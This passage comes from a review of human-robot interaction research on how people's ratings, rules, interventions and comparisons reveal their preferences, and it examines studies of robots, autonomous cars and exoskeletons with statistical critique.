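| Anthropomorphism | 25 | 0.803 | 0.036 |
| Perceived safety | 13 | 0.635 | 0.020 |

Only warmth and competence ratings had a statistically significant association with which robot people chose. A further analysis showed that people tended to choose the robot they had rated warmest or most competent. This analysis was needed to establish the direction, because both statistics would also detect an association if people consistently avoided the warmest robot.

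A U of 0.178 would mean that people chose the robot they rated warmest only about 64% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, if the three choices were equally common and the errors were evenly spread. Small samples inflate U. With 26 people and three options, unrelated ratings and choices would produce an average U of roughly 0.07, so likeability predicted choices no better than chance and the U for warmth is probably too high.

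Testing many dimensions also increases the risk of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, would require a p-value below about 0.006 for the eight dimensions in the table. Neither warmth nor competence meets that threshold. However, the research question had singled out these two dimensions, and if only those two tests count, the threshold is 0.025, which competence meets and warmth narrowly misses.

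Scheunemann and colleagues conclude that warmth and competence were the best predictors of which robot people chose, but the sample is too small to establish that they predict choices better than likeability does. A significant result for one dimension and a nonsignificant one for another don't show that the two differ. It is safer to conclude that a robot's average likeability can be a poor guide to which robot people will choose.

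One possible reason is that people were choosing which robot to interact with again, and they may find a robot pleasant but feel that they have seen enough of it. The choice was also hypothetical. Participants had no option to reject all three robots, so "no preference" could mean that someone liked them equally or wanted none of them.

### A robotic cat without its display

*What Does a Meow Mean?* (Chi, Rébola and Malle, 2026) tested whether older adults could understand a robotic cat designed for people who live alone. The cat communicates with meows, purrs, coloured lights, and icons on a small collar display. To remind its owner to take medicine, for example, it shows pills on the display, flashes red and meows three times.

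The researchers showed pictures and recordings of the cat to 315 people over 65. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions: the full set of signals, no sound, or no display. The participants imagined nine situations at home and wrote down what the cat might be trying to communicate. They then rated several possible meanings, and later went through the situations again.

The median share of correct written answers across the situations was 62% for the full version, 41% without the display and 70% without the sound. For the medicine reminder, 62% understood the cat in its full version, 41% without the display and 85% without the sound.

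Participants also rated how easy the cat was to understand, how much they liked it and how excited they would be to have one, all from 0 to 10. Chi and colleagues averaged liking and excitement and called the result "acceptance". After the second round, the full version scored 8.2 for ease and 6.4 for acceptance, while the version without a display scored 5.6 and 5.4. The effect sizes, or differences between the groups in standard deviations, were 1.18 for ease and 0.31 for acceptance. A standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary.

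Ease differed by 2.6 points and acceptance by 1.0, so the effect on ease was 2.6 times as large in points but 3.8 times as large in standard deviations. Acceptance scores varied more, with an implied standard deviation of about 3.2, compared with 2.2 for ease. Presumably some people loved the idea of a robotic cat and others had no interest in one, regardless of what was on its collar. With about 105 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on acceptance runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.58 standard deviations, so the true effect could be negligible or moderate.

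Chi and colleagues conclude that people accepted the harder-to-understand cat "barely any less" than the others. Participants clearly noticed the difficulty, since their ease ratings were much lower. They may have been willing to put up with it, but nobody asked them whether they would keep this cat, return it or prefer no cat at all.

Another possibility is that people cared little about understanding every signal. Some may have wanted the cat mainly for comfort, so the missing icons may not have affected what they valued. When participants imagined petting the cat, 88% understood its response without the display, slightly more than the 83% who understood the full version.

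The scale could also have been too insensitive to detect a larger loss. It did pick up some change, since acceptance of the full version rose from 5.9 to 6.4 between the rounds while acceptance of the version without a display stayed at 5.4. But each person saw only one version, so someone who had never seen the icons could find the cat confusing without knowing that a clearer one was possible. The wide variation between people also made differences between groups harder to detect.

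The results don't distinguish these explanations, and all three may be partly right. Showing the same people both versions and asking which they would take home would test for indifference. Asking them to choose between the version without a display and no robot at all would test for tolerance. The answers might also change with real use, where misunderstanding a meow could lead someone to miss a dose of medicine, a risk that nobody faced in the online experiment.

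### How people drive and how they want to be driven

People can also misjudge which behaviour they are choosing. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the common assumption that passengers want an autonomous car to copy their own driving. Fifteen students drove through a simulated environment, then returned on a later date to ride as passengers.

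The car drove in four styles: the student's own, another student's, an aggressive style and a defensive one. The researchers didn't tell the students that one style was their own. They changed the scenery, presented the driving tasks in a different order and smoothed out distinctive steering movements. They also avoided the phrase "driving style" to hide the experiment's purpose.

After experiencing all four styles on a task, the students rated each from 1 to 7 for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. Basu and colleagues treated the style rated highest for everyday use as the preferred one. They also calculated how defensively each person and each car drove, using measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed of turns.

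Students generally preferred a more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four tasks. Yet on each task, between 80% and 93% gave their highest preference rating to the style they thought was most like their own, though between 46% and 67% had misidentified it. The defensiveness of students' preferred style correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they believed was theirs, but their believed and actual styles correlated at only 0.40.

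Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But the students didn't describe their ideal style before riding, so the study doesn't compare what they said they wanted with what they later chose. Students might also have rated a ride as similar to their own driving because they enjoyed it, rather than preferring it because it seemed familiar.

The evidence that people prefer a more defensive style than their own is also limited. When the researchers analysed the four tasks separately, the preference was significant in only two. The overall test used about 60 pairs of scores from 15 people and appears to treat them as independent, although one person's answers across tasks are likely to be related. Most students also drove somewhere between the aggressive and defensive cars, so someone who wanted a slightly gentler version of their own driving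 might have had to choose a much gentler one. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that they found only the best of a few options.

Later studies mostly agree that people want a car to drive more calmly than they do. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024), 32 people completed rides in a more realistic moving simulator. They preferred a passive style, and the researchers could not confirm that people favour a car that mimics their own driving. Another ten people dropped out with motion sickness, so the results may not represent passengers who are especially sensitive to movement.

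In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke avoided the problem of offering only a few options by letting 14 people adjust the car themselves. The participants chose lower speeds, smoother acceleration and larger gaps than in their own driving. This is stronger evidence that people want something different from their own style, because they could have moved the settings closer to it.

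The main exception is *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation* (Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer and colleagues, 2022), in which 24 participants pressed buttons to give feedback while riding in a simulator. A replay of their own driving received the most positive responses, but it was significantly better only than the fast controller, especially on sharp bends. The study therefore gives little reason to think that people prefer their own driving style to a slower, human-like one.

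Individual differences may explain some of the disagreement. In *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, participants generally wanted an automated car to drive slightly slower than they would, but those who trusted such cars most wanted nearly their own speed. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, people found a defensive style more comfortable, while those who seek excitement found an aggressive style more natural. People could therefore rate one car highest on a questionnaire about comfort and another highest on a questionnaire about how natural the driving feels.

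### Politeness, novelty and Likert statistics

Participants may give answers they think are socially acceptable, including favourable answers about a robot the researcher seems to have built. Bartneck and colleagues recommend mixing items from different dimensions and adding irrelevant ones, such as optimistic/pessimistic, to hide what the questionnaire measures. Basu and colleagues hid the student's own style for a similar reason. These precautions make it harder to guess the desired answer, but a participant can still rate every robot generously.

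People also tend to agree with statements put to them. Schrum and colleagues describe an experiment in which 60% of participants agreed with a statement and 60% also agreed when researchers reworded it negatively. Including both positive and negative statements can reduce this bias, but the negative ones may confuse people or fail to mean the exact opposite. Word pairs like those in Godspeed may also reduce it because they don't give people a statement to agree with. But Scheunemann and colleagues note that some pairs are not true opposites, which can make them hard to answer.

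Novelty can raise a robot's ratings, because people don't yet know its limits, or lower them, because people expected more. Weiss and Bartneck (2015), in *Meta Analysis Of The Usage Of The Godspeed Questionnaire Series*, describe a study in which people who had already interacted with the humanoid robot NAO rated it as less intelligent than newcomers did. They also found nine studies that compared Godspeed scores before and after an interaction, but few specified what participants were rating beforehand, when they couldn't meaningfully rate behaviour they hadn't seen.

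Repeated sessions help show whether a robot's appeal wears off, as long as they are far enough apart. The second round in the robotic cat experiment was in the same online session as the first, and the whole session typically lasted under half an hour, so it could show learning but not whether the appeal wore off. Measuring that would require months of use in people's homes.

The number of questions also matters. A Likert item asks how strongly someone agrees with one statement, and a Likert scale combines several related items. Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four items for a complex attitude such as trust. Some short forms have fewer. *Tackling the Scaffolding Paradox* (2026), which tested a robotic interview coach, used a six-word version of RoSAS with only two words for each dimension. A shorter form saves time, but one unusual interpretation of a word affects the score much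 more.

A single item can be enough for a simple, concrete question such as "Which of these three robots would you choose?", because its meaning is clear without a set of related statements. Asking it several times could still show whether the person answers consistently, but adding questions about friendliness or intelligence would change what the researcher was measuring.

Schrum and colleagues found statistical or design problems in nearly all of the 110 papers they reviewed. Only three used a properly designed Likert scale and analysed it correctly. A common mistake was treating answers to a single item, which are ordinal, as evenly spaced numbers. About 56% of the papers did not report checking the assumptions behind their statistical tests, such as whether the errors followed a normal distribution.

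Another 11% tested several items related to one hypothesis without correcting for the number of tests. When Schrum and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction to the papers that reported p-values, an average of 40% of each paper's results were no longer significant. They caution that this correction is strict and that their review doesn't prove the papers' conclusions wrong.

One recommendation for single items is to report medians and use tests that don't assume evenly spaced answers. Researchers can use more conventional tests on the combined score of a well-designed scale if they check the tests' assumptions. Better statistics make researchers less likely to mistake a chance difference in ratings for a real one, but they can't establish that people would choose the robot with the higher score.

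Researchers can test this directly by letting people act on their choice. In the experiment with the ball-shaped robot, researchers could have let participants either spend another ten minutes with the robot they chose or leave early. The option to leave would have helped show whether they wanted to meet any of the robots again. But some might have stayed out of politeness or curiosity, so researchers would need to make leaving easy and repeat the offer once the robot was familiar.

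## Path rules and corrections: what users choose and what they leave alone

Besides answering questionnaires, people who supervise robots show what they want by setting rules before the robot starts and by stepping in while it works. These choices can be misleading evidence of preference, even though they directly change what the robot does. People may write a rule without knowing its drawbacks, and they may leave a behaviour alone because correcting it isn't worth the trouble.

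### Traffic rules for a factory robot

In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to write traffic rules for a robot that carried materials around a simulated factory. Participants could draw roads, zones to avoid and half-speed zones on a map. They knew where the pedestrian areas and loading docks were, and that the robot could avoid obstacles without any rules. Each participant wrote between 10 and 38 rules.

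Participants then saw up to 20 pairs of paths, each pair for one trip between two places. One path was the best so far, which at first was the one that followed the rules. The other might break some of the rules to save time. The screen showed how long each path would take and which zones or one-way roads it violated, and the participant had to choose one path.

### How each answer revised the rules

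The program gives each rule a hidden weight, measured in seconds, for how much time the robot must save to justify breaking it. The cost of a path P is

C(P) = t(P) + w₁φ₁(P) + … + w_dφ_d(P)

where t(P) is the travel time, φ₁(P) is the number of map segments on which the path breaks the first rule, and w₁ is that rule's weight per segment. Roads also have a negative weight, which rewards the robot for using them. The weights start at their strictest values, so the first path follows the rules wherever possible.

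Choosing path P over path R implies that C(P) ≤ C(R), and the program discards every set of weights that contradicts this. Suppose that driving around an avoidance zone takes 90 seconds and cutting across ten segments of it takes 60, with a weight of w seconds per segment. Choosing the shortcut implies that 10w + 60 ≤ 90, so w is at most 3, while rejecting it implies that w is at least 3.

The program can also apply one answer to other trips. Suppose a second shortcut crosses 20 segments of the same zone and saves 70 seconds. For this user, breaking the rule there is no worse than a 60-second delay, so the program can infer without asking that they would prefer the second shortcut.

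To generate an alternative, the program starts from the lowest rule weights that still fit the user's answers and searches for a path it has not yet shown. It does this for five randomly chosen trips and presents the path that saves the most time. After the last answer, it keeps the highest weights that fit, so a rule loses importance only if the user's choices require it.

### What participants chose

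All but one participant chose at least one alternative. On average, participants chose the alternative in 44% of interactions and moved away from the initial path in 62% of the tasks they saw. These choices are closer to preference than to acceptance, the term Wilde and colleagues use, because participants chose between two paths and could not refuse both.

Trips took 1.81 times as long under the initial rules as with no rules. The revisions reduced this to 1.55 times, cutting trip time by about 14%. People whose rules had slowed the robot the most also saved the most time, partly because they had more time to save.

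People who wrote more rules also moved away from the initial path more often. The correlation was 0.51 with the number of rules and 0.60 with the number of constraints those rules created. A single two-way road, for example, creates four constraints. One explanation is that the effects of many rules are hard to foresee, which fits the fact that the correlation disappeared among the ten participants who had used the system before. But a longer list of rules also gives the program more opportunities to save time by breaking one, so people who wrote more rules may have received more attractive offers.

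The results suggest that people's initial rules produced paths they liked less than others they had not yet seen. Like the passengers who misidentified their own driving style, they did not fully know what they were asking for. Almost half wanted to change their rules during the comparisons. A robot that followed the initial rules perfectly would have scored well on any measure of obedience, but users preferred a different path in about six of every ten tasks.

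The 44% figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because someone choosing at random would take the alternative half the time. The time savings don't rule out random choosing, which would also tend to shorten trips because the program looks for faster paths. Only four participants gave answers that no set of weights could explain, but this check detects only some inconsistencies. Repeating a few pairs would have revealed how many choices were deliberate.

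Each choice also concerned a single trip. The revisions gave the robot more freedom in how it moved around the factory, which made it less predictable. Someone who works there might value a robot that always keeps to its road, even if each shortcut looks reasonable on its own. Most of the participants were affiliated with a university engineering faculty, and none had to share a corridor with the robot.

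Some participants complained of having to choose between two paths they disliked. Others rejected an alternative because it broke one important rule and one minor rule, although they would have allowed the minor violation alone. An option to reject both paths would have let the first group record their objection, and letting people mark the part they disliked would have shown which violation the second group objected to.

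### Expert Intervention Learning

A supervisor usually sees only what the robot is doing and must decide whether to let it continue or take over. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduces Expert Intervention Learning, a method that learns from both decisions. The robot learns from the person's actions when they take over, and treats its own behaviour as good enough when they do nothing.

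The method assumes that some actions in some situations are good enough and the rest are not. The person leaves the robot alone while it stays in the good-enough region, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as it leaves that region, they take over and bring it back. Spencer and colleagues had in mind tasks with several workable approaches, where the user "doesn't really care to distinguish" between them.

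The robot learns a value function Q(s, a), which here represents the cost of taking action a in situation s, and chooses the action with the lowest cost. The person's behaviour places three constraints on this function:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for actions the person left alone;
- Q(s, a) > B for the robot's last actions before the person took over;
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for each action a that the person took while in control, compared with every other available action a′.

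The threshold B can be any number, because adding a constant to every cost doesn't change which action has the lowest cost. The researchers set it to zero. During training, the method penalises each violation according to its size. For an action the person left alone, the penalty is max(0, Q(s, a) − B). This is zero once the action is good enough, meaning its cost is at or below B, so the first constraint doesn't push the cost any lower.

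### Experiments with a small car

Spencer and colleagues tested Expert Intervention Learning on a one-tenth-scale car that had to drive along a corridor and around a sharp corner. In simulation, a program with a known cost function and intervention threshold acted as the expert. The method needed less expert control and less total driving than three others, including one that learned only from takeovers.

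The researchers also varied the simulated expert's threshold and got the best results from an intermediate one. A strict expert took over so often that the robot experienced few of its own mistakes, while a lenient one gave it too little to learn from.

A person then supervised the real car at the corner, with instructions to intervene based on collisions and jerky steering. The method that also learned from what the expert left alone needed 311 samples of expert control before the car consistently avoided collisions. The method that learned only from takeovers needed 223, but its steering ended up about 60% jerkier.

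When the expert drove, the car's average distance from obstacles was 0.675 metres. After Expert Intervention Learning, it was 0.396 metres, about 28 centimetres closer. This was good enough for the expert not to intervene, which shows that a supervisor can leave behaviour alone even when it differs from their own. The gap doesn't prove that the expert wanted the robot to leave more room, since people may want a car to drive differently from the way they do.

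A later paper, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), added an experiment with an inconsistent expert. In a racing game, the program playing the expert often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. The robot learned quickly at first, then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues suggest that a human novice might have a similar effect.

### Why utilities of 0.6 and 0.9 look identical

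If a supervisor steps in whenever a behaviour's utility falls below an acceptance threshold of 0.5, subtracting the utility from 0.5 expresses it as a cost with B = 0.

| Utility | Cost | What the supervisor does | Penalty if the robot learns this cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | steps in | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | nothing | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | nothing | 0 |

The supervisor prefers 0.9 to 0.6 but does not intervene in either case, so both behaviours produce the same record. A robot that learned a cost of −0.1 for both, or that swapped their costs, would fit the first two constraints equally well. The third constraint applies only while the supervisor is in control, so it cannot distinguish two behaviours that never lead to a takeover. Repeated pairwise comparisons could distinguish them, because under the Bradley-Terry model the supervisor would choose the better one about 57% of the time.

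Comparing robots by intervention rate can even favour the one that is worse for the user. Suppose one robot's behaviour always has a utility of 0.6 and never needs correcting. Another robot's behaviour has a utility of 0.9 in 80% of runs and 0.4 in the other 20%, which need correcting. Even without corrections, the second robot's average utility is 0.8.

Real supervisors do not apply an exact threshold, which makes it slightly easier to tell acceptable runs apart. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) also learns from both intervention and its absence, but treats intervention as probabilistic. Suppose the supervisor's judgement of a run varies around its true utility with a standard deviation of 0.1. They would then step in during about 16% of runs at 0.6 and about 3 in every 100,000 at 0.9, so enough runs would show which is better. But they would also almost never step in at 1.0, so no realistic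 number of runs could separate 0.9 from 1.0.

### Intervention rate as a measure

Researchers often use interventions to evaluate robots, but they count them differently. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines intervention rate as the share of time steps with an active intervention, averaged over runs. The survey also counts the robot stopping or requesting help by itself as an intervention, and warns that the results are highly sensitive to the choice of threshold. *I3L* (2026) reports the number of takeovers, their duration and the share of time they occupy. It also calculates a cumulative share for each operator, which avoids mixing strict supervisors with lenient ones.

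These counts can give different impressions of the same robot. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack. With an existing method, the supervisor took over 36 times and controlled the robot for 25.2% of the training steps. With their own method, the supervisor took over 17 times and controlled it for 18.1% of the steps. Takeovers fell by more than half, but the share of steps under the supervisor's control fell by only about 28%. If the two training runs were equally long, each takeover lasted about 50% longer on average with the new method.

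Some definitions of an intervention do not directly account for preference. *Habilis-β* (2026) runs a robot continuously, typically for an hour, and records an intervention when the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator aborts the run. This is a sensible measure of reliability, but a robot that finished every job on time with the mug's handle facing the wrong way would have no interventions unless the operator cared enough to stop it.

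Teegavarapu and colleagues also studied when people step in. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and the researchers compared its actions with those of a well-trained reference policy. People tended to intervene when the robot had recently stopped making progress, but the quality of its current action was nearly the same whether or not they intervened.

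A rule based on progress identified 61% of the moments when people were intervening, compared with 45% for a rule based on the quality of the current action. But only 17.5% of the moments flagged by the progress rule were real interventions, so it left much of people's behaviour unexplained. The supervisors were also watching for failure or insufficient progress, so the study provides little evidence about when people correct a robot's style.

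A correction also may not show what the person wants. By the reference policy's estimate, about 30% of takeovers left the robot further from completing the task than it had been before. Some of these people may have been trying a different solution, and others may have struggled with the controls. A robot that treated every correction as the preferred behaviour would learn from both kinds of takeover.

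### What it costs to step in

In *RLIF* (2023), a simulated supervisor may step in when their own action would be better than the robot's by more than an amount δ. The same idea can include the effort of intervening. If taking over would produce a result worth v to the supervisor, and the effort would reduce that benefit by c, they gain by stepping in only when the robot's behaviour is worth less than v − c, the value of their outside option of doing the job themselves.

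With v = 0.8 and c = 0.3, the threshold is 0.5, as in the table. A more skilled supervisor with v = 1 and the same c has a threshold of 0.7, so they correct a behaviour at 0.6 but leave one at 0.9 alone. If the first supervisor gets tired and c rises to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.3 and they stop correcting behaviour at 0.4. Their preferences are unchanged, but the intervention rate falls, so the robot appears to have improved.

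Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that supervising a robot requires attention even when the person never touches the controls. A robot that asks for help still demands attention. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a system interrupted people working at a computer. They took longer, made more errors and felt more anxious when the interruptions came during a task than at natural breaks.

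Users may also leave a movement uncorrected because they can't react in time. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people told a robot to stop when they noticed it making a mistake. For mistakes in the first step of a task, they took 5.1 seconds on average, and the fastest took 2.4. These times probably include a period before the mistake became visible. Still, a robot could swing a mug over a laptop and be clear of it before anyone said "stop", and the lack of a correction would then show only that the movement was too quick to stop.

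People may also wait deliberately. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), participants often waited until the end of the task to correct the robot. Novices in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping, while an experienced participant described giving it enough time to explore before stepping in. The intervention rate doesn't include faults that resolve themselves during the wait.

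Physical effort matters when a person has to move the robot by hand. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised an arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Corrections that took more effort tended to be more precise, though the relationship was weak. Someone who makes a rough correction may therefore be saving effort and still care about the exact position.

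The same experiment shows that people's tolerance depends on what they expect of the robot. The researchers programmed the arm to succeed in either 25% (the "poor" robot) or 75% (the "good" robot) of its 64 attempts if nobody intervened. People supervising the poor robot missed 11.3% of the corrections it needed, compared with 2.8% for the good robot. They made unnecessary corrections in 2.0% of the poor robot's successful attempts and 9.8% of the good robot's. They also corrected the good robot earlier when its movements were easy to interpret or followed a direct path. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the good robot to a higher standard and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt.

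They conclude that silence is a less reliable endorsement of a good robot than of a poor one, reporting that 7.1% of uncorrected attempts were failures with the good robot and 4.1% with the poor one. Those figures do not fit the other rates. The poor robot had 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes per person. Users missed 11.3% of the failures, or about five, and left about 16 successes uncorrected, so roughly a quarter of the uncorrected attempts were failures. The same calculation gives about 1% for the good robot. By this calculation, silence was a much less reliable endorsement of the poor robot.

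### When following a user makes the task fail

The people in these studies could have been inattentive, tired or unsure of what they wanted. Pathak and Krishna (2026) avoided these complications in *Who Taught the Robot That?* by using programs as users. They mainly asked how to remove one person's influence from a robot that several people have corrected. Because each scripted user has a fixed preference, the experiment can also measure whether the robot follows that preference separately from whether it completes the task.

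In the first of two simulated tasks, a robot picks up an object, carries it through one of two gaps in a wall and puts it down inside a goal band. The four users want different things:

| User | What the user wants the robot to do |
|---|---|
| A | use the lower gap and put the object near the bottom of the band |
| B | use the upper gap and put the object near the top of the band |
| C | move slowly, use the upper gap and put the object near the middle of the band |
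| H | put the object just beyond the edge of the band |

Users step in when the robot heads for the wrong gap, puts the object down too far from where they want it, moves too fast, or drives away from the object before picking it up. Some users then take full control until the end of the run, while others only nudge the robot, so its movement combines its own commands with theirs.

Nudges are a poor record of what a user prefers. With a correction strength of 0.3, the recorded action is 70% the robot's choice and 30% the user's. If the robot moves at a speed of 10 and the user wants 5, the recorded speed is 8.5, so a robot that copies it will still move too fast. The record also contains whatever earlier users taught the robot. When users took full control, Pathak and Krishna could undo one user's influence by repeating the remaining training sessions in their original order. No method they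 tried could fully undo it across the range of moderate nudges.

Preference match is the share of 100 test runs in which the robot passes the obstacle as the user likes and puts the object close to the user's preferred position. A robot can complete the task and satisfy any one of users A, B and C. It cannot satisfy A and B in the same run, because they want different gaps, so their preference matches can never add up to more than 100%. A robot with a 100% success rate could therefore be following B's preferences in every run, and the success rate would not show it.

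H's preference conflicts with the task itself. The robot fails if it puts the object exactly where H wants it, but when it succeeds by putting the object well inside the goal band, H steps in. H's corrections can therefore make the robot better at pleasing H but worse at the task. LIBERO-PeRM would not reward this, because it gives credit for a preference only when the robot completes the task, and it excludes preferences that change the goal.

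In the second task, a simulated arm puts an object on a shelf, but H wants it off the shelf. After A, B and H all corrected the arm, it succeeded in 33% of runs, compared with 60% when H took no part. The arm started with a success rate of 92%, so corrections from users whose preferences were compatible with the task also made it less reliable.

Pathak and Krishna call H harmful, which is reasonable if an operator has set the goal and H is mistaken. But the simulation would be the same if H owned the robot and wanted the object somewhere else. The success checker would then be using the wrong goal, and the robot it counted as failing would be doing what its user asked. Which description is right depends on who is entitled to set the goal, and neither the success rate nor the preference match measures that.

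## Exoskeletons: rating, tuning and pricing assistance

An exoskeleton is a powered frame that a person wears to help them move. Some give a small push at the hip or ankle to people who can already walk, while others move the legs of people with paralysis. Exoskeletons are good for studying preference because wearers can feel changes in the timing or strength of the assistance without having to watch the robot, and they can try dozens of settings in an hour.

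Researchers usually judge an exoskeleton by metabolic cost, the energy the wearer uses, estimated from their breathing. Medrano, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *The economic value of augmentative exoskeletons and their assistance*, call a reduction in this cost the "gold standard" for devices that assist able-bodied people. But the setting that saves the most energy may not be the one the wearer likes. In *Characterizing the relationship between peak assistance torque and metabolic cost reduction*, a study of running with ankle exoskeletons, stronger assistance saved more energy for every participant. The researchers stopped at a peak torque (twisting force) of 0.8 newton-metres per kilogram of body weight because of users' preferences about stability. Their fitted curve suggested that stronger assistance would have saved even more energy, so a program that measured only energy would have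 kept increasing the torque.

Wearers may not notice the energy an exoskeleton saves them. In earlier work with ten people, Medrano and colleagues found that metabolic rate had to fall by 23% before wearers could reliably notice the change, and most modern exoskeletons reduce it by about 14% compared with unassisted walking. Someone who prefers one setting to another is therefore probably responding to more than energy. Michigan Robotics lists pain, comfort, stability and satisfaction as factors that metabolic cost doesn't capture.

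Asking wearers which settings they prefer is slow because they must walk with each one before judging it. The survey *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026) describes collecting preferences as burdensome and quickly tiring for the user. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each minute of walking.

### COSPAR and LINECOSPAR: comparing one gait with the last

Wandercraft's Atalante exoskeleton moves the wearer's hips, knees and ankles through a precomputed gait. Because the machine does the walking, the wearer's energy use is a poor guide to how good the gait is. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) recorded energy use and found that it gave no information about what users preferred.

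COSPAR is an algorithm for finding the exoskeleton gait a wearer likes best. After each trial, the wearer says whether they preferred that gait or the previous one, or had no preference. They can also suggest an improvement, such as a longer step. COSPAR estimates a utility for every available gait, assuming that similar gaits have similar utilities, and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. To choose the next gait, it randomly draws one set of utilities that is plausible given the feedback so far and picks the gait with the highest utility in that set. This favours promising gaits but still lets COSPAR try uncertain ones.

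In the main experiment, three able-bodied people each completed 20 trials with step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. They then tried the gaits that COSPAR had estimated to be best, average and worst, without knowing which was which. All three ranked them in the predicted order, which had a 1 in 216 chance of happening by luck. However, the test was fairly easy because the three gaits were far apart on the estimated scale.

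COSPAR becomes impractical when a gait has many adjustable features, because it updates the utility of every combination after each trial. Ten possible values for each of six features would give a million gaits. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces LINECOSPAR, which considers only the gaits that already have feedback and those along one line through the current estimate of the best gait. LINECOSPAR picks a new random direction for the line in each trial.

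Six able-bodied volunteers used LINECOSPAR to adjust the length, duration, width and height of their steps and the tilt of the pelvis in two directions. After 30 trials, each compared their estimated favourite gait with four randomly chosen ones. They preferred the estimated favourite in 20 of the 24 comparisons, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand attempts, but one participant preferred it in only one of four. Beating random gaits is also weak evidence that a gait is the user's favourite, since a merely decent gait would often do the same.

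### Can a mechanical formula replace the questions?

Tucker, Cheng and colleagues also tested whether simple formulas based on the mechanics of walking could predict people's choices. A "static" formula penalises distance between the body's centre of mass and the centre of pressure under the feet, so gaits that keep the body over its support score better. A "dynamic" formula penalises distance between the swinging foot and the place where it should land. A third formula combines four such terms, with weights fitted to the other five participants' choices. The table shows the percentage of each person's choices that each formula predicted.

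| Formula | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 100 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Static | 50 | 75 | 37.5 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 64.6 |
| Combined | 75 | 100 | 62.5 | 75 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 68.8 |

The results range from 12.5% to 100%, and both extremes come from the fifth person. The static formula predicted all of this person's choices, while the dynamic formula predicted only one in eight. Because 12.5% is much worse than guessing, the dynamic formula's predictions still contain information, and reversing them would make them right 87.5% of the time.

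Tucker, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the dynamic and combined formulas capture the preferences of everyone except the fifth person. That is reasonable for the combined formula, but the dynamic one did no better than guessing for the third person and worse than guessing for the sixth, and its average was slightly below that of the static formula. A single choice also changes a percentage by 12.5 points, which is a large difference. The researchers also draw a safer conclusion, that one formula is unlikely to suit everyone.

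Researchers still need to ask the wearer. But, as with the two ways of placing the mug, comparisons alone cannot show whether the wearer would willingly use even their favourite gait.

### How ROIAL's ratings fix the level

Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, added ratings to the comparisons. Their algorithm tries to map how much a person likes gaits across the whole range, instead of searching for a single favourite, while avoiding gaits that feel unsafe or very uncomfortable. The wearer gives each gait one of four labels:

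1. **Very bad:** it feels so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wants to repeat it.
2. **Bad:** the wearer dislikes it but doesn't feel unsafe or uncomfortable.
3. **Neutral:** the wearer neither likes nor dislikes it and would try it again.
4. **Good:** the wearer likes it and would keep walking with it for a long time.

The wearer can also say whether they preferred the current gait to the previous one. ROIAL treats both answers as noisy evidence of the same utility u. Three thresholds, t₁, t₂ and t₃, divide the utility scale into the four labels, and the probability of label j is

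P(label j) = σ((tⱼ − u) / c) − σ((tⱼ₋₁ − u) / c)

where σ is the function that turns numbers into probabilities in RoboArena's ranking model, and a larger c means noisier ratings. The outer limits, t₀ and t₄, are minus and plus infinity.

Suppose the thresholds are 0, 1 and 2, and c is 0.25. A gait with a utility of 0.5 would be labelled "bad" 76% of the time, "very bad" and "neutral" 12% each, and "good" less than 1%. If every gait's utility rose by 1, the comparisons would stay the same, but this gait would now be labelled "neutral" 76% of the time. The thresholds therefore fix the absolute level of utility, which comparisons leave undetermined. When two gaits are both labelled "good", only the comparisons can show which is better.

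It is less clear which threshold marks acceptance. The labels refer to willingness to continue but do not specify an alternative, so the outside option still matters. "Very bad" is described as never wanting to repeat the gait, which suggests t₁. But someone who would tolerate a "bad" gait for a minute in a laboratory might refuse to use it every day, which would put their threshold at t₂ or t₃. Someone who cannot otherwise walk might find even a "very bad" gait worth using to cross a room.

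People may also use the words differently. Li, Tucker and colleagues set the thresholds and the amount of noise in advance instead of estimating them for each person. ROIAL will therefore record lower utilities for a wearer who is reluctant to call anything "good" than for a generous rater who enjoys the gaits just as much.

### Avoiding bad gaits and mapping the rest

ROIAL cannot know beforehand which gaits a wearer will want to avoid. It considers a gait for the next trial if

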